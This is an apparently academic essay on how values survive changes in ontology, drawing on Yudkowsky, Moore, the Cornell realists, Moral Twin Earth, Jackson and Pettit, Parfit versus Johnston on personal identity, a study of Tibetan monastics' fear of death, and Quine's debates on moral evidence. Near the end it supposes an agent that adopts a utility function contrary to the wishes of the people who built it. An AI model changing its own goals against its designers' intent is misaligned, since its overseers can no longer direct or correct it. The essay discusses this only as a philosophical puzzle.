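Suppose people had always valued the heat of fires and the heat of chillies as the same thing, warmth. Physicists then find that a fire has fast-moving molecules and that a chilli at room temperature does not. Yudkowsky says we could decide that there are two kinds of valuable warm thing, each of which keeps the old value, or the discovery could change how we feel about one of them. He offers no rule for choosing, and says this case would be a more complicated rescue.

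The number of kinds also depends on which science we use to classify them. Chillies contain capsaicin, which activates the same nerve receptor as temperatures above about 43 °C. A physicist would see nothing in common between chillies and fires here, but a physiologist would group them by that shared receptor. Someone who valued heat for the sensation can therefore keep a single value that covers both, while someone who valued it for keeping pipes from freezing has learned that her value never included chillies.

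Value correspondence doesn't determine how much each new kind is worth. If "warm thing" used to be worth 10 and covered fires and chillies in equal numbers, then valuing each kind at 10 satisfies the averaged form of the requirement, but so does valuing fires at 18 and chillies at 2.

In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that people had been using the name "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Both still count as jade, and buyers still want both, but they pay far more for the best jadeite. By contrast, people who learned that their gold was iron pyrites did not conclude that there were two kinds of gold. They had wanted gold because it keeps its shine and banks will buy it, and neither is true of pyrites. So how people divide the old value seems to depend on what they wanted the thing for, which we can't learn from chemistry.

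### A theory of value built on caloric

People's theories about why things are valuable can also rest on mistakes. Suppose a man enjoys warmth, comes to believe that warmth is a fluid called caloric, and concludes that caloric is what is valuable. Yudkowsky thinks the man has three options when physicists abandon caloric. He can save his theory by looking for whatever most resembles caloric, which might be electricity. He can stop caring about warmth. Or he can return to the feeling he had before he heard of caloric and work out what it was responding to, in terms of the new physics.

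When a theory of value grew out of a factual error, Yudkowsky favours going back to what motivated the theory. A believer might hold that goodness is whatever God commands, and then lose her faith. She could mourn the gap this leaves, look for the nearest thing to a God and obey that, or return to the feelings that first drew her to the theory. Yudkowsky expects most people in her position to find the third option most appealing.

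Alice believes in private property, then begins to wonder whether anyone can own atoms, since her own body constantly exchanges them with the air. Her belief never depended on a false theory of matter, so she can keep it and say that she owns a changing collection of atoms.

The man with the caloric theory may not need to choose between his theory and his feeling. Energy explains most of what caloric was used to explain, so if he looks for whatever fills that role, rather than for a fluid, he will end up valuing warm rooms again. But if he also believed that keeping a hot house was selfish because the world has a fixed stock of caloric, he should drop that principle, since you can make new heat by rubbing your hands together. Physicists revised the caloric theory in a similar way, keeping the calculations about mixed water and dropping the fluid, although they could use thermometers to check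 which parts to keep.

Returning to our earliest feelings is harder when a good principle came from a doubtful belief. Yudkowsky points out that belief in souls created equal by God helped people to see that slavery was wrong. Babies aren't born with a view about equal rights, so someone who gave up the theology and returned to her earliest feelings might lose the principle too. He also presents the opposing argument that people are so bad at constructing moral theories that most of the ones they hold are incoherent, evil or both, and that a method which tried to respect them all would reach no coherent result. He doesn't choose between the two arguments. He suggests several possible rules, such as keeping a theory unless that would stretch it enormously, and considers the possibility that we can't yet work out which rule would lead to results that horrify us.

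Sometimes there is no earlier feeling to return to. Yudkowsky imagines aliens born with the sense that their Hive Queen knows everything and that her commands are right. If they discover that she doesn't know everything, they can't undo a belief they were born with. They might decide to obey any queen who knows a great deal.

### Can "good" be given a bridge law?

So far we have asked what to do when something we value, such as warmth, turns out to be made of something else. We wouldn't need to ask this if a bridge law connected "good" itself to the new theory. We could use that law to identify which states of the new theory are good, just as we use one to identify which are hot.

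G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) gives the classic argument that no such law could follow from the meaning of the word "good". Suppose someone claims that "good" means "pleasant". Gloating over a rival's failure can be pleasant, but we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the two words meant the same, the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought that a similar question would stay open for every proposed definition. He concluded that goodness is a simple property that can't be identified with any natural one.

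Philosophers later found a gap in this argument. An open question shows that two expressions differ in meaning, but as Horgan and Timmons explain, expressions with different meanings can still refer to the same property. For example, "This is water, but is it H₂O?" was an open question in 1700. The answer was yes, though nobody learned that by studying the word "water".

Richard Boyd, a philosopher at Cornell, applied this idea to ethics in 1988. On his theory, a word refers to a property when causal connections between the two tend, over time, to make what people say with the word roughly true of the property. People could recognise water, and had learned true things about it from each other, long before they knew any chemistry. Boyd thought that "good" might be connected to some natural property in the same way. His fellow "Cornell realist" David Brink suggested that moral properties concern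 what helps human beings survive and flourish. Nicholas Sturgeon, a third, argued that moral properties could be natural even if we never described them in non-moral words.

### Moral Twin Earth

The philosopher Tristram McPherson says that someone who believes in moral facts might have hoped to apply the best theory of ordinary descriptive words to moral words too. He counts Moore's argument and Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth argument as the two most influential challenges to this hope. The Moral Twin Earth argument is meant to show that moral words work differently from ordinary descriptive ones.

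They adapted it from a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. On Twin Earth, the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. People there call it "water". If a visitor from Earth says that water is H₂O and a local says that it isn't, they aren't disagreeing, because they are talking about different liquids, and learning the chemistry would end the argument.

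In their 1996 version, Horgan and Timmons replace Twin Earth with Mars. They suppose that all humans, if they thought about it well enough, would agree on a moral theory in which only consequences matter. The Martians would also all agree, but on a theory of duties that can hold whatever the consequences. So different properties lie behind the human use of "right" and the Martian use of the corresponding word. Suppose a human says that it is right to break a promise to save more lives, and a Martian says that it isn't. On Boyd and Brink's view, as Horgan and Timmons reconstruct it, the human and the Martian are talking about different properties, and both may be correct.

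That seems wrong. If humans and Martians met, they would translate each other's moral words and argue about promises. Horgan and Timmons think the same may already be true on Earth. Putnam described a colleague, Robert Nozick, who thought that all government welfare spending was impermissible and, Putnam believed, that even the public school system was wrong. If the two men's principles would still differ after any amount of reflection, the Cornell theory seems to imply that they had been talking past each other.

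*The 2-D Argument Against Metaethical Naturalism*, a 2016 blog post, makes a related point about how words apply to imaginary worlds. If our lakes had turned out to contain a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O, we would say that water is XYZ, and that an imaginary planet with lakes of H₂O has no water. Moral words don't seem to depend in this way on which world is ours. A cruel act is wrong whether we think of it as happening in our world or in an imaginary one.

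Defenders of moral facts have replied. *Good on Twin Earth* rejects the argument but treats it as a serious challenge to anyone who wants moral truths without definitions. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* offers the Aristotelian answer that "good" always needs a noun to complete it. A good knife and a good pillow share hardly any physical properties, but we call both good in the same sense because each does well what such things are for. So "good" could mean the same thing on Earth and Mars even if different properties made humans and Martians good.

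Even if one of these replies works, the Martian case makes a discovered bridge law for "good" less useful than it first appeared. The chemistry of water leaves nothing further to decide, but the human and the Martian could agree about every fact, including which property underlies each one's use of "good", and still have to decide whether to break the promise.

### Yudkowsky's answer to Moore

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* presents Yudkowsky's own theory of what "right" refers to. He identifies it with what we would come to want if we knew more, had considered more arguments and understood ourselves better. A friend does something like this on a small scale if you ask her for orange juice and she finds only lemonade in the refrigerator and brings you that instead.

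He compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. The number isn't written on the apples, but we can still miscount them. If there were six apples and a pill made us see seven, there would still be six. In the same way, a pill that made you want to murder people wouldn't make murder right. Your brain would be trying to answer a different question, and the answer to the original question would stay the same.

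Yudkowsky replies to Moore that an identity can be true without being obvious. Whether 1,001 is divisible by 7 is an open question for anyone who hasn't done the division, even though the answer is fixed (1,001 is 7 × 143). The calculation Yudkowsky has in mind is far longer, and nobody can complete it, so whether its result is good will feel like an open question indefinitely.

This deals with Moore better than with the Martians. Each person's "right" refers to the result of their own extrapolation. Yudkowsky accepts that a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible isn't mistaken about what is right and doesn't even disagree with us about it. He gives up the intuition that a valid moral argument ought to persuade any rational being, because such a machine is a counterexample to every version of it. That is easy to accept for a machine that never argues about morality, but harder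 for Martians who do argue and offer reasons that some humans find persuasive.

### Near enough occupants

Frank Jackson's approach starts from the role of moral words. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) use a method for defining scientific terms from Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. To define "temperature", we collect what people believed about it, for example that bodies left in contact come to share the same temperature and that mercury expands as temperature rises. We then replace the word with x throughout and define temperature as whatever property x makes these statements true. If physicists find such a property, the bridge law follows from the definition and doesn't need a separate assumption.

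For morality, the collection consists of what Jackson and Pettit call folk morality. Some of its statements link ordinary facts to moral ones, such as that inflicting suffering is bad. Others link moral terms to each other, such as that the best option is always permissible. Others link moral beliefs to action: people who come to believe that they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. If T is all of this joined together, with the moral terms replaced by x₁ to xₙ, and x₁ stands where "right" used to be, then

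y is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ) is true and y has x₁.

The right side of the "if and only if" contains no moral words, so this is a sort of bridge law. Moore's question can still feel open because nobody has finished working out which properties fit.

This approach has an advantage over a bare identity because its statements about action make motivation part of the role of "right". A property can't fill that role unless people who believe that an act has it have some tendency to do the act. With a bare identity, we can learn that warmth is molecular motion and feel nothing about molecules.

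Probably no property fits everything people now believe about right and wrong, since some of those beliefs conflict. Jackson and Pettit therefore use "mature folk morality", the theory we would reach after removing the mistakes and contradictions. Even then, they ask only for properties that fill the roles nearly enough. Their precedent is the word "atom", whose meaning once included being impossible to split. When physicists split atoms, they dropped that condition and continued to believe in atoms. Yudkowsky's aliens would be doing something similar if they kept obeying a queen who knew a great deal but not everything.

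J. L. Mackie, the best-known opponent of this view, argued in 1977 that nothing in the world could be what moral language requires, so all our moral claims are false. Jackson and Pettit note that he then spent the second half of his book discussing what we ought to do, which they take as a sign that he too relied on near enough occupants. They also argue that moral words help people who live together settle competing claims, which would be hard to explain if the words referred to nothing.

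Usefulness is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the word "caloric" was useful too, even though no such substance exists. Agreeing on what a word means also may not settle what to want. We could agree to call the nearest available thing "right" and then find that it lacks the part we cared about, as a believer might if someone offered her the nearest thing to God.

More than one occupant may also be near enough. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that a folk morality weak enough to be sure to fit something may fit several things. Horgan and Timmons turn this into a dilemma. If we put a complete moral theory into T, the Martians again mean something different by "right". If we put in only what everyone accepts, such as that right acts have something to do with human flourishing, many rival theories will fit equally well.

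Jackson and Pettit hope that debate will bring people's considered judgements together, but they admit it may not. We might end up with several similar theories, and some moral disputes would then turn out to be about words. They add that every account of moral language faces this possibility, because two people are never guaranteed to mean the same thing by a word. This is a fair defence of their theory of meaning, but it doesn't help someone who was relying on the role to tell her what to value. For example, two quantities in relativity come close enough to filling the role of Newton's "mass", so an agent that wants mass still has to choose between the gravel and the moving weights.

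## Did a reductive view of persons change what people care about?

Most people care much more about staying alive than about warmth, and survival, like warmth, may not be what it seems. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it isn't, and that this should change how we feel about our own future. Mark Johnston, an influential critic of Parfit, agreed that we probably have no souls but thought our ordinary concerns could stay as they were.

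### Parfit's account of survival

In *The Unimportance of Identity* (1995), Parfit imagines pressing a button on a machine that records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy. The man who wakes up on Mars seems to remember pressing the button. Some people think Parfit has travelled very fast, while others think he has died and a replica has taken his place. Both sides agree that the man on Mars is exactly like Parfit, as one white billiard ball can be exactly like another, but they disagree about whether he is the same man.

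If each of us had a soul, whether a future person was Parfit would depend on whether that person had Parfit's soul. Parfit thought that we might have had souls, but that we have no good evidence that we do. He argued that, without souls, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events. He called this view reductionism. On this view persons still exist, just as nations do, although a nation consists in people living together in certain ways on some territory. Some Buddhist texts go further and deny that there are any persons at all.

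On Parfit's view, survival consists in physical continuity, psychological continuity, or both, and there is no further fact about whether someone has survived. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, explains that two people at different times are psychologically connected if there are direct links between them, such as a memory or an intention, and psychologically continuous if overlapping chains of strong connections join them. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing from when she was ten, so she is hardly connected to that child. But she is still continuous with her, because she remembers a lot from when she was forty, and at forty she remembered a lot about being ten.

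Reductionism implies that the question "Will I survive?" sometimes has no answer. Suppose surgeons replace some of your cells with exact duplicates in a single operation. If they replace none, you wake up. If they replace them all, the result is much like the trip to Mars, which we will assume would kill you. If the question always had an answer, there would be a point in between where a few more cells made the difference between life and death. Nobody could find that point, because whoever woke up would feel sure of being you. Parfit thinks there is no such point, and that in some of these cases it is neither true nor false that you survive. We would know everything that happened and would only have to choose how to describe it, as when someone replaces half the parts of an audio system and asks whether it is still the same one.

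An agent whose old ontology contained only "I survive", worth 100, and "I die", worth 0, has no value for such a case. De Blanc's translation map φ could assign the case to each old state with probability ½, giving it a value of 50. But that would treat the operation as a gamble with an even chance of waking up, and on Parfit's view the outcome doesn't depend on chance.

### The division case

People have lost the use of half their brain through a stroke and survived with little psychological change. Parfit supposes that either half of his brain could support his whole mental life. In one operation, surgeons destroy half of his brain and move the other half into a body just like his. Since he could survive losing half his brain and could survive a brain transplant, he should survive this too. In another operation, they transplant each half into a different body. Two people wake up, each with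 his character and apparent memories.

The two survivors can't both be Parfit, because then they would be the same person, yet one could be asleep while the other was awake. Neither is a better candidate than the other, so he concludes that neither is him. But he is related to each of them exactly as he was to the one survivor of the first operation, and that relation contained everything that mattered in survival. So identity can't be what matters. According to Parfit, what matters is that at least one future person will be psychologically continuous with him, or have enough of his brain, or both.

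He compares this to a community in which couples always have twins, and children who grow up without a sibling suffer psychological damage. Parents there believe every child needs a twin. When some couples start having triplets, those children have no twin but are no worse off.

Some philosophers describe the division differently. Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, mentions one view on which two people shared the original body all along, and another on which the patient survives as both people, as the tiger survives in both Bengal and Sumatra. On either view, identity is preserved, so the case doesn't show that we can do without it.

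Parfit also assumes that a relation can't lose its value because someone else has it too. But an heir's claim to an estate is worth half as much when a second heir turns up, although his relation to his dead aunt hasn't changed. Still, it is hard to believe that a second successor could make the operation as bad as death, and this is the best reason to accept Parfit's conclusion about the case.

### Arguing from below and from above

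Parfit's other argument, which Johnston calls an argument from below, doesn't rely on cases where a person divides. Parfit claims that if one fact just consists in certain others, only those other facts can matter. Since survival just consists in facts about continuity, he concludes that it can't matter in itself.

To see its appeal, suppose all of Parfit's brain cells have a fatal defect, and surgeons can replace them with sound copies. They could do this in a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain, or they could remove all the old parts before putting in any new ones. If survival requires the same brain to continue, Parfit survives the gradual treatment, as a ship survives having its planks replaced one by one, but dies in the second treatment. Yet both treatments put the same new cells in the same places, so it seems strange to welcome one and dread the other because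 of the order in which the surgeons work.

Johnston replied in a 1997 chapter, "Human Concerns without Superlative Selves". He argues from above that because survival matters, whatever it consists in matters too. The order of the surgeons' work doesn't matter in itself, but it matters if the patient's life depends on it.

Johnston also objects that if everything is physical, Parfit's premise implies that nothing matters, including psychological continuity. Every fact would consist in facts about particles, and no particle's path through space matters in itself. Johnston thinks we should reject the premise. Hidalgo illustrates the point with a painting, which can have a value of its own even if its paint and canvas are valuable only because they make up the painting.

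Parfit answers by restricting the premise. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill and then learn that there is a copse there, you have learned only that "copse" is a word for such a group. He thinks survival is related to continuity in the same way. Facts about particles are different, because you could know how every particle in someone's body moved and understand all our concepts, and still be unable to work out everything important about her. So the restricted premise applies to survival but doesn't imply that nothing matters.

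On a reductive view, caring about survival over and above continuity would be caring about a word. Parfit compares this to knowing that he will feel seasick when he crosses the Channel. He may wonder whether seasickness counts as pain, but the answer won't make the crossing any better or worse.

Johnston replies that we can't discover the truth of reductionism by thinking about concepts. Parfit rejected souls because there was no evidence for them, and he allowed that strong evidence of reincarnation would have counted in their favour. Hidalgo thinks Johnston's reply succeeds, and he recommends a more radical Buddhist form of reductionism that he believes can avoid it. Parfit may have a simpler defence. We need evidence to rule out souls, but once we have done so, the step from continuity to survival could still depend only on how we use the words "same person".

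This dispute is about a bridge law, and it resembles the question of whether the law linking temperature to molecular energy is a convention or a fact. Kowalczyk thinks the laws linking persons to continuity need not be linguistic, because the facts about continuity are compatible with there being no persons, and we can't create things by using words. Physicists could measure molecular energy independently and might have found that the temperature law was wrong, but no one has proposed a measurement that would show whether the man on Mars is Parfit.

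Johnston's argument is most convincing when applied to pain. Kowalczyk asks us to suppose that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre (a standard example in philosophy, though the science is doubtful). A-delta fibres are similar but have a fatty coating. Nobody cares about the coating for its own sake, but we would care about it a great deal if it determined whether a creature was in pain.

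Parfit's argument is most convincing for a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart is still beating. We can correctly call the patient alive. Someone who argued from above could say that being alive is good, so the heart should keep beating as long as possible. Parfit would first ask whether the heartbeat does the patient or anyone else any good. If it doesn't, he thinks the fact that the patient is alive gives us no further reason to keep the heart beating.

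Parfit can accept what Johnston's side says about pain, because he believed that whether a creature is unconscious or in great pain can't be just a question of how to describe it. The dispute therefore depends on whether the question of survival is more like a question about pain or more like asking whether a few trees count as a copse. To a surgeon who knows all the facts about the brain, it may look like the question about the copse. But the patient wants to know whether he will feel anything tomorrow, which sounds much more like a question about pain. Parfit replies that asking what you can expect to feel is only another way of asking whether the person who wakes up will be you.

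### What ordinary concern depends on

Johnston also claims that ordinary people's concerns never depended on a soul or any other further fact. Someone who saves for retirement usually has no theory of what makes her the same person at seventy. Johnston says, in a phrase Kowalczyk quotes, that ordinary practice has "given no crucial hostages to metaphysical fortune". He adds in *Reasons and reductionism* (1992) that when our practical concerns withstand criticism, the boundaries they mark are as "deep" as any boundary can be.

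If Johnston is right, our concern for ourselves passes the test of value correspondence. In ordinary life, nobody divides or travels by replica, so the old concept of a person applies without trouble, and Johnston keeps the old concern there unchanged. He can treat division as a new case outside the old domain. *Johnston on fission* (2004) attributes to him the claim that division has no implications for what is valuable in the actual world, and argues that he gives no good reason for this claim, even if it is true.

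Parfit revises our special concern for our own future even in cases that the old view of persons already covered. He thinks this concern may weaken once we become reductionists, and that we may see it has no basis. Connections such as memories also come in degrees, whereas identity doesn't. Kowalczyk describes a man who works hard in his twenties and can spend his savings on a month's holiday at 35 or, thanks to compound interest, two months at 45. Around 40 he has bouts of amnesia and changes of character, though not enough to make him a different person. If identity is what matters, the two-month holiday is better. But if we weight each month by how strongly he is connected to his younger self, say 0.8 at 35 and 0.3 at 45, the earlier holiday is better, by 0.8 to 0.6.

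Milder changes than brain surgery happen to everyone, so Parfit's values can reverse old preferences in ordinary lives too. He could reply that the old theory was never adequate, even for ordinary lives, because it included a deep further fact that doesn't exist. People who believed in it could still predict who would wake up in their beds each morning. Their concern should survive if it was attached to the memories, plans and body that continue from day to day, like the wish to be punctual, which relativity didn't affect. If it was attached to the further fact, it is more like the campaign against miasma, which doesn't exist either.

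Johnston later became less confident that ordinary concerns are safe. On one naturalistic view, a person is a series of stages spread out in time. The first thirty years of your life also form such a series, with thoughts and feelings of its own. Johnston calls these shorter series personites. In his example, a man struggles to learn Hungarian for the sake of a summer in Budapest. Many of his personites share in the effort but end before the trip. If personites count morally as persons do, ordinary prudence exploits them. Johnston concludes that something is wrong with the naturalistic view. Kowalczyk sides with the earlier Johnston and argues that most of ordinary ethics could survive even if personites did count.

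### Tibetan monastics and the fear of death

Buddhists have taught for centuries that there is no continuing self, and that understanding this removes the fear of death and makes people more generous. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, tested whether this understanding has those effects. They questioned monks and nuns from Tibetan monasteries in India, lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus around Varanasi, and Americans recruited online. They also asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer some of the questions.

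Participants rated how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Americans averaged 78.7 and the monastics 6.1. Every monastic answered 0 for five years ahead. Participants also rated their belief in an unchanging core self from 1 to 7, and ticked statements that helped them cope with the prospect of death. One was that no self stays the same across time anyway.

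Nearly 1,600 people then rated how much they feared dying within a year, on a scale that included four items about the destruction of the self or personality. In the last task, participants imagined that they had six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six more months. They could keep it or let it go to a stranger with the same disease. They made this choice ten times, as the time the stranger would gain rose from a month or less to more than five years. The last column of the table gives the percentage who kept the medicine every time. The core-self score of 5.45 is an average for all the Americans.

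| Group | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Use the no-self belief to cope | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Always keep the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | not asked |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34% |
| Christian Americans | 5.45 | 0% | 3.11 | 26% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 | 9% | 3.33 | 31% |
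| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | not asked |

The researchers had predicted that the monastics would be the least afraid and the least attached to their own lives. But the monastics, who denied the self most firmly, feared losing it much more than any other group did and were the least willing to give up the medicine. Their overall fear of death was similar to that of most other groups, and they believed in an afterlife as much as the others did.

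Nichols and colleagues suspect that the monastics hold the doctrine sincerely but still feel like the same person from year to year, because remembering an experience makes it seem like one's own. They point to the life story of the Tibetan saint Milarepa, who describes his overwhelming grief on finding his mother's bones and gives no sign that he regards the grief as someone else's. Tibetan philosophers distinguish a learned belief in the self, which argument can remove, from an inborn one that only long meditation can remove, and none of the participants were long-term meditators.

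Parfit expected something like this, writing that even after accepting reductionism we may still feel, at some level, as if it were false. So the result doesn't refute his view of what we ought to care about, but it does count against expecting the concern to fade once someone accepts the argument. The other five groups give Johnston some support. Their average belief in a core self ranged from about 3 to 5.5, but their fear of losing the self hardly varied. If fear depended on that belief, the Hindus and Americans should have been more afraid than the lay Buddhists. However, if Nichols and colleagues are right about memory, the fear may depend on a feeling of being a lasting self that people share whatever beliefs they profess, which is closer to Parfit's diagnosis.

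The study compared different groups at one time and didn't follow anyone through a change of belief. Monastics differ from other people in many ways besides doctrine, so we can't conclude that denying the self made them afraid. They may have thought their lives would do more good than a stranger's, which would explain why they kept the medicine. The coping question is also hard to interpret. Two thirds of the Hindus ticked the statement that no self stays the same, although as a group they believed firmly in a core self.

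Alternatively, the monastics may have misread the fear scale. On the original form, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 meant "totally incorrect", and the researchers reversed the scores afterwards. If the monastics had read the scale backwards, their true average would be 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. But that wouldn't explain their answers about the medicine, which didn't use this scale.

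All the Buddhists in the study belonged to Tibetan exile communities or came from Bhutan, so other Buddhist traditions might give different results. Garfield, Nichols and colleagues also report that growing up in a Buddhist culture significantly affects people's attitudes, sometimes in unexpected ways. The same four researchers wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent replication. However, Nichols and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's beliefs about whether the self persists did affect how much they gave to charity and what punishments they thought proper.

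## What plays the part of data when values are carried over?

Parfit and Johnston could have agreed about everything that happens in a brain transplant and still disagreed about whether to dread it, and no measurement would have settled the matter. Physicists, by contrast, can check a new theory against measurements that don't depend on it. If the theory predicts 5% too much energy for a thrown ball, it conflicts with those measurements, even if every physicist comes to prefer it.

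Suppose the agent with the temperature goal adopts a utility function that gives warm and cold rooms the same value. The agent leaves the heating off all winter, predicts that the thermometer will read 12 degrees, and is right every time. The new function conflicts with the old one, and perhaps with the wishes of the people who built the agent, but it contains no mistake about the room.

Adopting a utility function also changes the evidence, whereas adopting a theory of gravity has no effect on the planets it describes. An agent chooses in line with whatever utility function it has, so its choices after the change will fit the new function perfectly.

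A utility function that describes someone's wants can be false. An economist might infer from a shopper's receipts that she prefers tea to coffee, and next month's receipts could show that he was wrong. The utility function that an agent acts on doesn't describe anything in this way, and value correspondence is a requirement on this kind of function. In physics, a new theory has to meet the equivalent requirement because it must fit the old measurements, so we need to know whether anything could play the same role for values.

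### Quine on ethics and science

In *On the Nature of Moral Values* (1978), the American philosopher W. V. Quine regretted the "methodological infirmity of ethics as compared with science". He thought that the events a scientific theory predicts connect it to experience, as people's acts do for a moral code. We can check a prediction against events that happen independently of the theory, but we can judge an act "only by our moral standards themselves".

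Alican (2021), in *Quine on Ethics*, finds four claims in this passage, about evidence, justification, truth and objectivity. The claim about truth is that scientific statements may still correspond to the world, while ethical statements can only cohere with each other. Alican thinks all four claims depend on what we can observe. We see an act and form an opinion about whether it is moral, but we never see its morality.

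Machado's *Quine, Flanagan e a base metodológica da ética* repeats an example from Roger Gibson, who defended Quine. Two scientists who disagree about whether a container holds acid can settle the dispute by dipping litmus paper into it and seeing whether the paper turns red. Two people who disagree about whether someone acted wrongly may disagree about whether the person lied, or they may agree about that and disagree about whether lying is wrong. Machado says that nature can't settle either dispute. This seems too strong for the first, since a recording might show what the speaker said and knew. It is right about the second, which is the kind that matters here, because an old and a new utility function can conflict even when all the facts are settled.

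### Flanagan's consequences and White's feelings

Owen Flanagan replied in 1982 that Quine's complaint was inconsistent with the rest of his philosophy. Quine was a holist. He thought that we test our statements against experience together, so when a prediction fails we have some choice about which statement to give up. If no statement of physics can be tested alone, ethics seems to be at no disadvantage. Gibson answered that Quine's holism was milder than this. Quine had warned readers not to overstate it, and he held that observation sentences such as "It's raining" have empirical content of their own.

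Flanagan also argued that experience can test a moral code through the consequences of acts, which can surprise us. The Victorian councils that built drains against miasma could see from the number of cholera deaths that the drains were worth having. Much practical argument works this way. But the number of deaths supports building drains only for someone who already wants fewer people to die. In *W.V.O. Quine on Ethics and Correspondence Theory of Truth*, Olowoniyi makes the general objection that the ethical rule determines the practice that is supposed to test it. Quine had accepted that we can justify one value by showing that it serves another, but added that some ultimate ends must remain "unreduced, and so unjustified".

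In *On Gibson's Defence of Quinean Ethics*, Oyedola and Oyedola (2012) think Gibson refuted Flanagan, but they point out that this doesn't prove Quine right. They think ethics and science have such different goals that we shouldn't compare their methods at all. That may be fair to ethics, but borrowing the correspondence principle from physics already involves comparing their methods.

Morton White, Quine's colleague at Harvard, thought feelings could do for ethics what sensations do for science. Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, describes White's main example. A woman believes that it is wrong to take the life of a human being and that a living fetus is a human being. She has an abortion and doesn't feel that she has done anything wrong. White compares this feeling to litmus paper turning an unexpected colour, which could lead a chemist to question the theory, the earlier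 measurements or even her own eyes. The woman can likewise give up her moral principle, or she can keep it and change her description of the world by giving up the belief that a fetus is a human being.

Quine answered that emotions are not enough like sensations. Anyone who speaks English and is standing in the rain will agree that it is raining, whatever else they know. Quine compared this with "That's outrageous", said by someone who sees a man stealing a wreath. Everyone might agree in that case, but the same words apply to many other acts, and whether those are outrageous depends on information that not every witness has. If you see a man cutting the lock off a bicycle, you may be outraged until you learn that he has lost his key. For Quine, science is objective because everyone who receives the same stimulation gives the same verdict on it.

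### Are scientific observations any purer?

White replied that scientists' observations depend on background knowledge too. A physicist may say "That's green" because an instrument shows a certain wavelength, a reading that would mean nothing to most people. Philosophers call such observations theory-laden. Quine later accepted that no adult's observation sentences are entirely free of theory, but he still thought some come close. A child can learn most of what "It's raining" means just by being out in the rain, and adults are rarely mistaken about it.

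Sinclair argues that this leaves room for moral observations. "That's outrageous" is too complicated for a child to learn by looking. Flanagan preferred a sentence about the cruelty of torturing a disabled man, but Jay Campbell, another of Quine's interpreters, objected that judgements of cruelty also depend on what people know. Sinclair settles on "That's bad", which a child can partly learn by seeing certain acts and its parents' reactions to them.

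Parents do more when they teach a child "That's bad" than when they teach the word "rain". The child can already tell rain from dry weather and needs only the word, but with "bad" the parents also decide which acts go together. A child in a family that enjoys cockfighting would learn just as quickly, and just as much by looking, that cockfights are good.

Still, the reply closes part of the gap. An observation that depends on theory can still test a theory, as long as it could come out differently from what the theory's supporters expect. Walter Kaufmann used a good deal of electrical theory to interpret his measurements of fast electrons, but the results could still have contradicted anyone's expectations. Feelings can also differ from what our moral beliefs lead us to expect. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that helping a slave escape is a kind of theft. He sets out to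 report his friend Jim, but when the moment comes he can't do it.

Huck decides that he is too weak to do right, and keeps the principle. Most readers think he drew the wrong conclusion, but he could go on drawing it for the rest of his life. Physicists who distrusted Kaufmann's early results could wait for better apparatus, whereas Huck can only have more feelings, and he has already decided to explain those as weakness.

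### Harman's cat and Sturgeon's reply

Gilbert Harman, in *The Nature of Morality* (1977), accepts that all observation is theory-laden but argues that ethics and science differ in what best explains their observations. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give his two examples. In the first, you see some youths setting fire to a cat, and you see at once that it is wrong. In the second, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of fast particles visible, and thinks "There goes a proton." Both of you rely on prior beliefs. But the best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a proton, whereas the burning cat and your moral beliefs can explain yours. Harman argues that you would have had that thought even if nothing were really right or wrong.

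The Cornell realist Nicholas Sturgeon thinks the children's act was wrong because it was gratuitously cruel, so if it hadn't been wrong, it would have been a different act. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) gives the example that the children might have been petting the cat, in which case you wouldn't have thought they were doing wrong. Your judgement therefore depends on the wrongness. Sturgeon adds that moral facts explain other events too, as Hitler's moral depravity explains why he instigated the Holocaust.

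Peped's *Summary* raises one worry about Sturgeon's view, which is that an explanation without moral terms is always available. Hitler's depravity consisted of his hatreds and ambitions, for example, and these might explain what he did just as well. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, instead denies that observations can support a theory only if the theory explains them. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, although the storm doesn't make it fall. If she is right, we can test moral principles the way we test scientific ones, but she thinks an important metaphysical difference remains.

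Even if Sturgeon wins this argument, it would not count against a new utility function that ignores the pain of cats. His reply assumes that gratuitous cruelty is wrong, which a supporter of the new function no longer believes. She can say that burning cats is harmless fun, and that you thought otherwise because you saw the flames and were brought up to disapprove. Her explanation uses the same cat, flames and upbringing as Sturgeon's. In the physics case, by contrast, someone who stopped believing in protons would still have to explain the trail.

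Sturgeon was answering Harman, not trying to convert people who have no objection to cruelty, so this isn't a failure by his own standards. But an agent could even accept that cruelty is wrong and still give that fact no weight in its choices. Moral facts would then be evidence about morality but not against the agent's utility function.

### Past choices

Like measurements, anything that took their place would have to stay fixed when the theory changes and be able to count against a proposed utility function.

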